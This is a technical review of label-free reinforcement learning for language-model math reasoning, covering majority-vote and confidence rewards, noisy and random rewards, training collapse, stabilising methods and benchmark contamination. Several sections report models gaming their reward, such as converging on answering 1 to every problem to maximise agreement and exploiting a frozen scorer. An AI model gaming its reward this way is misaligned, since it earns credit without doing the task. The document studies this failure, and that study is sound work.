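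Under the formula for misdirection, the model can make some progress at first even if every label is wrong. With 32 prompts, unaligned errors of the same size as the correct gradients, and the alignment of 0.0066 that Wilson and colleagues measured on prompts with wrong majorities, R is 0.91. Without shrinkage, the update would be 42 degrees from the correct one, so more of it would point in the right direction than in any other. But the estimate doesn't cover problems on which no sample is correct. The same 32 problems also return at every step, so their errors don't average out over time.

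The damage may have stayed small because the training signal disappeared once the samples for each problem agreed. He et al. suggest that the model adapted to these few problems without changing much elsewhere. That would explain why training did little harm, but not why it helped on other benchmarks. Better formatting or general sharpening could explain the improvement even if the labels contained no useful information.

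### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* seems to contradict these findings. In it, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong labels that the same model had produced. They started with supposedly wrong answers from an earlier study, found that 16.4% were correct or could not be confirmed as wrong, and removed them, which left 12,769 problems.

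Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels reduced accuracy at every rate they tested, compared with training on correct labels. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction method designed for random errors did not help at 50%, even when they gave it the true error rate.

The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from the correct ones, because it already tended to give the wrong answers. Its responses became shorter and less varied. After training with wrong labels on every problem, it still did better than the original model on a single attempt. With several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the original.

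Gupta and Joshi reconcile this result with studies that found training robust to noise by noting that those studies mostly tested random reversals rather than systematic errors. Wrong majority votes are also systematic errors, so this distinction doesn't settle why they can still improve the model.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Zhu and Kang emphasise that wrong labels do worse than correct ones, and Wilson and colleagues also found that voting did worse than the verifier. He and colleagues found improvement over the starting model, as did Zhu and Kang on single attempts. Training on wrong labels can therefore be better than no training but worse than training on correct labels.

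The training conditions also differed in ways that should make fixed wrong labels more harmful:

- With wrong labels on all problems, no correctly labelled problems remain in the batch to outweigh the errors. Voting always includes problems with a correct majority if the model is competent enough.
- Zhu and Kang used batches of 64 prompts. By the formula, 10% unaligned errors in such a batch cause about as much misdirection as 30% in a batch of 256.
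- They went through the data three times, or about 600 steps, with the same wrong label for a problem each time. The voting run of Wilson and colleagues lasted 26 steps and used less than a quarter of its 29,000 problems.
- Their labels came from the original model and stayed fixed, while voting produces new labels as the policy changes. In the test at step 20, labels from the original model delivered much less of the correct update.

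Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. In the 32-problem experiment, the same wrong answers won the vote for hundreds of steps without destroying performance on other problems, which suggests that repetition is not the only cause when performance does collapse.

Researchers still disagree about what wrong labels teach. Zhu and Kang also trained a model with a reward of 1 for any response that put an answer in a box, right or wrong. That model did at least as well as the one trained entirely on wrong labels, so they conclude that the wrong labels added nothing to the model's reasoning. Wilson and colleagues argue that the vote's update points in the same direction as one based on correctness, but they didn't compare it with a reward for formatting alone, so some of the agreement they measured could come from formatting that both rewards encourage.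 The 13 corrected majorities suggest that voting also improved the answers themselves. Measuring how much would require training the same model on the same problems with votes, with fixed wrong labels and with a formatting reward, then comparing the majority answers on new problems.

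## When training on agreement collapses

Wilson and colleagues' voting run lasted only 26 steps. In longer runs, accuracy often rises and then falls, even though the samples agree with one another more and more. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes, using 16 problems per step and 32 responses to each. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on separate competition benchmarks. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training.

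On MATH and a set of older AIME problems, training with voting worked about as well as training with reference answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy with voting peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a run with reference answers kept improving. The peak came before the model had seen every problem once, so repeated exposure to the same problems can't explain the fall. On MATH, accuracy also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

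As performance fell on DAPO, the average vote reward, which is the share of samples that agree with the majority, jumped. The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same time. The policy had learned to produce matching answers whether or not they solved the problems.

### One answer to every problem

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model wrote incoherent text and gave 1 as its final answer to every problem. A policy that always answers 1 earns the same full vote reward as one that solves every problem correctly, because in both cases all the samples agree. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training will tend towards the constant answer when that is easier to learn than solving the problems.

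A model that learns to agree with itself on each problem can end up giving the same answer to all of them, probably because training on every problem updates the same parameters. Suppose that on a hard problem, three of 32 samples guess 1 and no other answer appears more than twice. Then 1 wins the vote and is rewarded. If 1 is also a common guess on other hard problems, their wrong labels also reinforce guessing 1, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. As the model guesses 1 more often, 1 wins more votes. Wilson and colleagues found almost no alignment between errors at the start of training, so a habit like this would have to develop later.

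In the run described earlier, where accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the model also ended up answering 1 to almost every problem. Gupta and Joshi note that the training reward rose as accuracy fell. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a milder case, in which Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science problems. At step 846, its sampled responses gave 0 as the answer to both a question about the mass of sugar in a solution and one about the speed of a wheel. In both responses, the model's reasoning reached the correct result (68.4 grams for the sugar) before it put 0 in the final answer box. A model can therefore use the shortcut for its final answer while it is still able to solve the problem.

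A developer without reference answers could check for this shortcut by counting how often the same answer wins the vote on unrelated problems. This wouldn't detect a slower decline in which answers still vary from problem to problem.

### How five rewards fail

He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k. Their default run made one pass through the data in about 270 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem. Early in training, rewarding agreement with the majority vote matched or exceeded rewarding agreement with reference answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the benchmarks fell.

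Reward accuracy fell too. In one of these runs, according to Gupta and Joshi, it dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. A fall of this size doesn't by itself show that the policy's answers got worse. If L is the label accuracy, and the majority answer and the correct answer have average shares m and p on the problems with wrong labels, then

reward accuracy = L + (1 − L)(1 − m − p)

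With L = 0.5 and m + p = 0.4, reward accuracy is 0.8. Once every group is unanimous, m is 1 and p is 0, so reward accuracy falls to 0.5 even if no label has changed. The drop in benchmark accuracy is therefore better evidence of collapse than the drop in reward accuracy.

He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately and found different patterns of failure.

| Reward | Late in training | Explanation |
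|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | accuracy declines gradually | the reward depends on final answers, so it doesn't favour particular tokens |
| Self-certainty | accuracy declines gradually | moving away from a uniform distribution is a weaker pressure than maximising probability |
| Sequence probability | responses become very short | every additional token lowers the product |
| Token entropy | responses repeat themselves | predictable tokens improve the average |
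| Average log probability | responses repeat themselves | predictable tokens improve the average |

The last three rewards push response length in different directions, as a small example shows. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −0.5, and the policy then adds 300 tokens of repeated text, each so predictable that its log probability is −0.01. The average rises from −0.5 to about −0.13, although the reasoning is the same. The sequence's total log probability falls from −50 to −53, so a reward based on sequence probability would discourage the repetition.

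### What changes the timing

To find out whether poor settings caused the collapse, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature (which controls randomness), the number of responses, the KL penalty and the number of updates per round of sampling. With majority voting, the number of updates mattered most. Training collapsed within 20 steps with a separate update for each problem in a batch of 64, and was most stable with a single update per batch. The researchers attribute this difference to outdated rewards, since by the later updates the policy differs from the one that generated the answers used in the vote. More updates per round also give the policy more chances to change.

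Training collapsed sooner with more responses per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, but lasted for the whole pass with eight or fewer. He and colleagues suggest that a larger group strengthens the signal in favour of the majority. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that votes over more responses gave steadier improvement, but Wang and colleagues trained on only 83 problems. A temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse but lowered the peak, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

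With the most stable combination of settings, collapse still came at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that the model's initial knowledge, rather than engineering choices, determines the timing. Their results only partly support this, because although tuning didn't prevent collapse, it changed the timing for the same model from about 20 steps to about 1,000.

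#### The number and difficulty of the problems

The size of the training set made a larger difference. He et al. took random subsets of DAPO-17k with between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

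The model trained on the smallest set 600 times and on the largest only about once, so stability came with far more repetition. Shafayat and colleagues explain this from their own training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The samples for each problem soon agreed, so the training signal disappeared. Accuracy stayed high because the model had settled on a separate answer for each problem. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement.

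He and colleagues give the related explanation that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. However, they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, so it doesn't directly show how much the model changed on other problems. Their test-time experiment gives more direct evidence, since training on the 40 AMC 2023 problems improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without collapse. Even training on the 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, described in the previous section, didn't cause collapse.

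Even on small sets, average accuracy can look good while correct minority answers disappear. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of test-time voting in which, across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% were newly learned, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

Difficulty matters as well as size. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, for three passes. This took about as many steps as one pass through the full set, but accuracy didn't collapse, and it ended up comparable to the accuracy from training on all of DAPO with reference answers. Choosing the problems by how often the original model's samples agreed worked about as well as choosing them by accuracy, and it needs no reference answers. The vote reward quickly stabilised at around 0.9, so there was again little left to learn from. Training on the same subset also avoided collapse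 with Qwen3-14B-Base, although longer training might still have caused it.

#### The starting model

He and colleagues then compared models on the same data. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, fell to almost zero reward accuracy by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model fine-tuned on worked reasoning, stayed above 0.8 throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned with *Tulu 3* data improved at first and collapsed later.

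Fine-tuning didn't always delay collapse. Among the Qwen models, the ordinary instruction-tuned version reached complete agreement by about step 180, as the base model did, while the version specialised in mathematics was more stable. Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned version lasted longest. He and colleagues also compared two pairs of models by size, and the larger model collapsed earlier in both: Qwen3-4B before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama derivative before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the errors in the votes more readily.

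### Collapse as a test of the model

Because models collapse at such different times, He and colleagues propose using the timing to choose which model to train with verifiable rewards. Their Model Collapse Step is the first step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. If a model collapses later, its confidence should be a better guide to correctness, so it should gain more from a verifier.

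They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, comparing each model's Model Collapse Step with its improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO-17k with reference answers. They report that the two correlate strongly, and that the Model Collapse Step predicted improvement better than the gap between the original model's pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. They estimate that the seven runs used about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion for training the models with reference answers.

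The sample is only seven models, and their results fall into two clusters, three below 25 steps and four above 110. A strong correlation could therefore come mainly from one difference between the clusters, such as model family. AIME 2024 is also a small benchmark, and Qwen models may have already seen some of its problems, so the measured improvements are uncertain.

The test from He and colleagues needs reference answers as they define it, although they also say it needs none. Reward accuracy compares each vote-based reward with the one the reference answer would give. A version without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as the sudden jump in agreement or the same answer winning on every problem. Someone would then have to check that this sign predicts improvement equally well.

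### Does falling entropy cause the collapse?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, use the entropy of the policy's next-token predictions to explain why accuracy rises and then falls. They trained Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems with three of the confidence rewards (self-certainty, token entropy and average log probability) and left majority voting for later work. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually to below its original level. With 128 problems per step, the peak came about a third of the way through the first pass over the training problems.

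They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, all three rewards reduce entropy. The argument starts from an approximation for the change in entropy after one update:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π, Δθ)

Here π is the probability of a token, Δθ is the change in its score (the number the model converts into a probability), and the covariance is over the tokens the policy might choose. If training mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

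Training on agreement helps at first, mainly because the model follows the required answer format more reliably. Zhang and colleagues found only a small improvement in reasoning during this phase. Later, the model uses fewer transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often appear where it is uncertain how to continue. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of writing "wait" or "but" and reconsidering at each of ten points in a solution. It will reconsider at least once in 97% of its solutions. If training lowers the chance to 5% at each point, it will do so in only 40%.

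The same theory would explain why base models gained more than instruction-tuned ones. Base models start with higher entropy and follow instructions less well, so lowering their entropy would help them more. To test this, Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained the resulting models with self-certainty.

He and colleagues object that base models have higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapse sooner. They conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and can't predict which models will fail. This is compatible with the finding of Zhang and colleagues, which explains how much a model gains at first rather than how long the gain lasts. A base model can have the most to gain from better formatting and still collapse first.

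The entropy explanation fits the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues less well. The model's text was close to random, so its token entropy was very high, but its final answer never changed. Majority voting bases the reward only on the answer, not directly on the tokens before it. Loss of entropy may therefore explain collapse under confidence rewards better than under voting. These experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show whether training on code with confidence rewards would behave the same way.

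### Is collapse inevitable?

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues doesn't prove their claim that collapse is eventually inevitable. If every problem settled on its original majority answer, as the theorem describes for a single problem, accuracy would usually rise to the original label accuracy and then level off. Reward accuracy would settle at the same level, which for any reasonably capable model is far above the 1% that marks collapse. To end up answering 1 to everything, the policy has to abandon its original majority answers, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

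*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* attributes the collapse in its own experiments to a similar result, but that result also treats each prompt separately. In what they call a proof sketch, He and colleagues extend their argument to several other rewards. The sketch assumes that each update favours the response with the higher reward, and it excludes self-certainty, under which a more probable response doesn't always earn a higher reward.

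The argument about constant answers shows that a policy can earn the highest possible reward and still be useless, but it doesn't show that training will reach that policy. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, unanimous groups produce no update, so a policy that has settled on a different answer for each problem also stops changing. Training on small problem sets seems to stop there. With a steady supply of new problems, the policy can't settle on an answer to each one, and a general tendency toward agreement becomes more useful for earning reward.

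The experiments show that collapse is common on large problem sets, with some exceptions. The distilled Qwen model kept its high reward accuracy. Self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved accuracy much when He and colleagues varied the number of responses, although Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving under the confidence rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested. Any of these exceptions might still have collapsed with longer training. The evidence so far supports the prediction that collapse is inevitable in prolonged training on large, varied problem sets, but nobody has proved this for these conditions.

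### Stabilising training without outside information

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak by checking accuracy on a held-out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, but this requires reference answers. Other methods try to make the agreement signal more reliable.

One method is to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once, stored them and trained against them. Training was much more stable than with repeated voting, and performance was comparable. A model that always answers 1 is then rewarded only on problems whose stored label is 1. But the labels can't improve with the policy, which is why old labels did worse than current votes in the test by Wilson and colleagues.

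Freezing the scorer of a confidence reward is less effective than storing labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a frozen copy of the model scored self-certainty, and the policy learned to exploit it by about step 100. When the current policy was the scorer, training lasted the full 150 steps. A frozen scorer can be exploited because it can reward any text that is predictable to it, whereas a stored label rewards only a particular answer to each problem.

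Co-rewarding uses two other ideas. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises them as agreement across related questions and a slowly updated teacher. The first works like the vote across paraphrases described earlier. The teacher is a copy of the policy that changes more slowly, so a sudden change in the policy's behaviour affects the labels only after a delay.

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, test whether an answer survives a deliberate disturbance of the model. The program first samples a group of responses in the usual way. It then makes a temporary copy of the policy and takes one gradient step that lowers the probability of the tokens in those responses, with the largest reductions for the most confident tokens. The altered copy produces a second group. If an answer has share p₀ in the first group and p₁ in the second, its score is

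2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is high only when both are reasonably high. The answer with the highest score becomes the label. Responses that match the label receive a reward of 1, and those that match only the original majority receive 0.5. The program then discards the altered copy and updates the real policy. It trains on the first group alone until average agreement exceeds one half, then uses both groups.

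In the restaurant problem, the wrong answer, 96, makes up 40% of the first group, and the correct answer, 108, makes up 30%. If 96 falls to 20% in the second group and 108 rises to 35%, 96 scores 0.27 and 108 scores 0.32, so the label changes to 108. If 96 still leads in the second group, with 35% to 108's 25%, it scores 0.37 against 0.27 and the label remains wrong.

Du and colleagues trained three models for two passes through about 14,000 DAPO problems. The table gives average pass@1 over eight benchmarks, in percent.

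| Training signal | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 27.8 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| Co-rewarding with paraphrases | 30.6 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
| Co-rewarding with a slow teacher | 29.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Reference answers | 31.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 |

Dual Consensus has the best average of the label-free methods for all three models, but it leads ordinary voting by only about one point or less on the two Qwen models, where ordinary voting still finished well above the starting point. The results show better performance over two passes, but the most stable run of He and colleagues lasted roughly four, so they don't show that Dual Consensus would prevent a later collapse. The version of Co-rewarding with paraphrases also had some outside help, because a larger model,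 Qwen3-32B, wrote the paraphrases.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues replace the vote with the model's own judgement. The program groups responses by final answer and summarises the reasoning of one response from each group. The model then compares the summaries, and the answer from the most plausible one becomes the label. A correct answer can therefore become the label even if few responses reach it. Pass@1 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than with ordinary TTRL. That difference is less than three problems, and ordinary voting tends to remain stable on such a small benchmark anyway.

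Gupta and Joshi conclude that such stabilisers delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong, because the training program computes the reward entirely from the model's outputs. If the correct answer to the restaurant problem were 96 instead of 108, the samples, labels and updates would be the same. These methods can therefore help only where correct answers differ from wrong ones in the model's behaviour, such as by surviving a paraphrase or a temporary change to the parameters. If the policy has learned to leave appetizers out of every bill, it will probably answer 96 to every paraphrase, after a small disturbance to its parameters, and when it compares the solutions.

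## Gains that do not depend on correct rewards

Most of the evidence that voting works is a rise in benchmark scores. To show that agreement carried information about correctness, the rise must be larger than a reward without that information would produce. Uninformative rewards produce surprisingly large gains in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which many of these experiments use.

### Random, wrong and format-only rewards

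In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward between runs. (The first author is not the Shao who introduced GRPO.) Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the original model's most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
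| Wrong majority | the same, using only problems whose majority answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | any non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

A random reward has a Youden's index of zero, so it should push the model in no consistent direction. This holds even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, because most of the penalised ones are then correct too. With the probability of a reward changed to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, accuracy fluctuated at first but still rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one group in 60 contains a rewarded response.

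Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with reference answers, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with either reference answers or majority votes. Random rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

### A useful habit

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a behavior learned in pre-training. Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The training gradually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If each kind of response had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the observed gain.

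Making a Qwen2.5-Math model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

Writing code can't explain all of the gains. The format reward stopped helping when it excluded responses with code, but the wrong-majority reward raised MATH-500 accuracy just as much with this restriction. A reward for avoiding heavy repetition also helped, so the model probably has several habits that training can strengthen.

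OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, wrote code in 98.0% of its responses, but its accuracy was higher without code (40.0%) than with it (21.0%). Only rewards based on reference answers or majority votes made it write less code. This is evidence that majority votes carry information that random and format rewards lack, because they moved the model away from a common but harmful habit. However, only rewards based on reference answers raised its accuracy significantly.

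### Does clipping strengthen the habit?

If random rewards favour no behaviour on average, something else must make the habit grow. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the growth to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move the policy.

In these experiments, GRPO's clipping limits are 80% and 120% of a token's earlier probability. Between the limits, random upward and downward updates cancel out. Above the upper limit, GRPO ignores upward updates but still applies downward ones, and below the lower limit it does the reverse. A token with an earlier probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only raise its probability. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, and clipping then pushes its probability back down. Overall, clipping favours tokens that were already probable.

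To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. The average gain disappeared, although some runs still reached high accuracy by chance. Two of the three methods also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight, so those runs are hard to compare with the original.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping lowered the policy's entropy and removing it raised entropy, but accuracy could improve in both cases, so falling entropy doesn't explain the gains either.

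Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's effect. But this calculation ignores direction. The sum of random pushes from n responses grows in proportion to √n, while the sum of pushes in a consistent direction grows in proportion to n. A perfectly consistent push that is 17 times smaller than the random ones would therefore match their total after about 290 responses, and each batch had about 2,000. Real clipping is less consistent than that, so the calculation doesn't settle whether clipping matters. The training runs are better evidence, but their results conflict.

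### Did the model already know the problems?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that benchmark problems were in the model's training data. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem and measured how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
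| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question about powers of two, and solved it. The Qwen models had almost certainly been trained on many of the older problems.

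The gains from uninformative rewards were also smaller on newer problems. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong-majority rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, while rewards based on reference answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, reference answers had a clear advantage. All the other rewards, including majority vote, changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These numbers are imprecise because each set has only 30 problems.

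The newly generated arithmetic problems mentioned earlier provide a cleaner test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the small gains from random rewards on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones, while correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance above the best of 16 samples from the original model. However, besides being new, these problems differ from MATH-500 in that they contain no story or algebra and their answers have many decimal places, so habits that help with competition problems may be of little use.

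Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in benchmark problems change, which it couldn't do by recalling the old answers. When they reworded the problems as different stories, the model stopped writing code. It may therefore have memorised methods for familiar kinds of problem as well as particular answers. If so, the explanations based on contamination and on useful habits partly overlap.

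*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats problems that the model gets right only after training as leaked. This assumes part of what the study needs to show, because better formatting or a change of method could also explain the new correct answers.

### Do stronger models improve anyway?

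Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the full explanation because random rewards also help strong models outside the Qwen family. With random rewards and no clipping, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its updates became unstable and its accuracy fell sharply. But they also say that this model's base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation.

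Their theory measures how much of a perfect verifier's signal random rewards destroy. If n of G samples are correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct samples a total advantage of n(1 − n/G), before the division by the standard deviation. With random rewards, the average loss is

n(G − n)/G

and its variance is a quarter of that. In a group of 16, the average loss is 4 when eight samples are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage and so are more likely to improve.

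The formula supports only part of this conclusion. It explains why accuracy fluctuates less when a model is right most of the time, but not why accuracy should rise. Because n(G − n)/G equals n(1 − n/G), the average loss always equals the perfect verifier's entire signal, which leaves nothing to favour correct answers. The loss is also the same for two correct samples as for 14, so by this measure a very weak model loses as little signal as a strong one.

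Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains from random rewards to the training algorithm's heuristics and the evaluation method.

### Learning how to present an answer

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's measured accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts, and its accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. The lowest score came from the model's official prompt, which they used in their main experiments, and the highest from a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin. Adding irrelevant text therefore raised accuracy by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards.

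The starting score is low partly because the evaluation program couldn't read some answers. With the official prompt, it could read only 78.9% of them. If the unreadable answers had been right as often as the others, accuracy would have been 62.6%, a gain of about 13 points, which is close to the gain from the format reward. But the Latin prompt produced fewer readable answers than one of the ordinary prompts (84.1% against 93.1%) and still had higher accuracy, so readability isn't the only factor.

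*Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that adding the chat template, the fixed layout that marks out a user's message, sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models, which never trained on it. Much of the apparent gain from training is a return to the accuracy the models already had without the template.

The experiments on clipping may disagree partly because, when a model starts so far below what it can do, many different changes could raise its score, including some that happen by chance. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved, and clipping, memorisation and formatting could all contribute.

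### What a convincing comparison needs

The difference between the trained model's score and the original model's score includes all these effects. A better estimate of what voting contributes also subtracts the gain from an uninformative reward, using the same model, problems and number of steps. The table applies this to the MATH-500 gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Baseline | Extra gain from majority vote | Extra gain from reference answers | Vote's share |
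|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.1 | 29.1 | 93% |
| Format reward | 13.3 | 15.3 | 87% |
| Random reward | 5.7 | 7.7 | 74% |
| Wrong majorities only | 3.0 | 5.0 | 60% |

Voting still beats every uninformative reward, but the part of its 27.1-point gain that might come from correct labels shrinks to between 3 and 13 points. The smallest differences are 10 or 15 problems out of 500, so the percentages in the lower rows are rough. The last row is a demanding baseline because wrong majority answers may contain useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to correct, so rewarding them reinforces mostly sound reasoning.

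A convincing comparison therefore needs several controls:

- **A random reward**, to measure what the training algorithm and chance do without any information.
- **A format reward**, to measure how much comes from giving a readable answer. The starting score should also come from a prompt that suits the model.
- **More than one model family**, because a habit that helps Qwen can hurt Llama or OLMo.
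- **Problems written after the model's training data**, in larger numbers than the 30 in one year's AIME.
- **Several random seeds**, since runs with uninformative rewards vary widely.

In its conference version, *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a routine check, and Gupta and Joshi include all five controls in their proposed reporting standards.

Among the main results on voting, the comparison by Shao and colleagues comes closest to meeting these requirements. It includes both baselines, ten models from three families and the AIME 2025 problems, but they describe repeated seeds only for random rewards. The votes came from the original model and stayed fixed, so the comparison doesn't directly test repeated voting.

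Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, and compared it with the original models and with training on true answers. Neither comparison separates the effect of agreement from the effects of formatting or memorisation, and Qwen2.5 models could partly reproduce three of the four benchmarks in the paper's main results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to memorisation, but formatting could still explain some of it. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on their ten models, the Qwen models improved strongly and most of the others gained little or nothing. They didn't tune the settings for each model, which may have limited some models' gains.

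Du et al. also trained models from two families on separate problems, and voting improved their Llama model much less than their Qwen models. He et al. used three families and repeated some runs with three seeds, mainly to study when training collapses.

Wilson and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing update directions instead of benchmark scores. In both Qwen and Llama models, they found that the direction of updates from voting closely matched the direction from the verifier. A random reward has no consistent direction, so it couldn't produce this match. But some of the match may still come from formatting, and their accuracy gains come from a Qwen3 model on MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models too.

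## Whether training adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable

Even a gain that passes all these controls can reflect either amplification or new ability. Amplification means training raises the probability of correct solutions the starting model already produces. New ability means the trained model solves problems the starting model almost never solves. Amplification is broader than sharpening, because training with a verifier can also raise the probability of a correct answer the model rarely gives.

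A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so whether a problem counts as newly solved after training depends on how many attempts the starting model gets.

### What pass@k can detect

The usual test compares pass@k for the starting and trained models at a large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret the result. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k stays near or below the starting model's, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the starting model could already produce. If the trained model solves previously unsolved problems with the same large number of samples, training has added ability.

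The table shows how pass@k depends on the chance that a single sample is correct.

| Chance per sample | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | about 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

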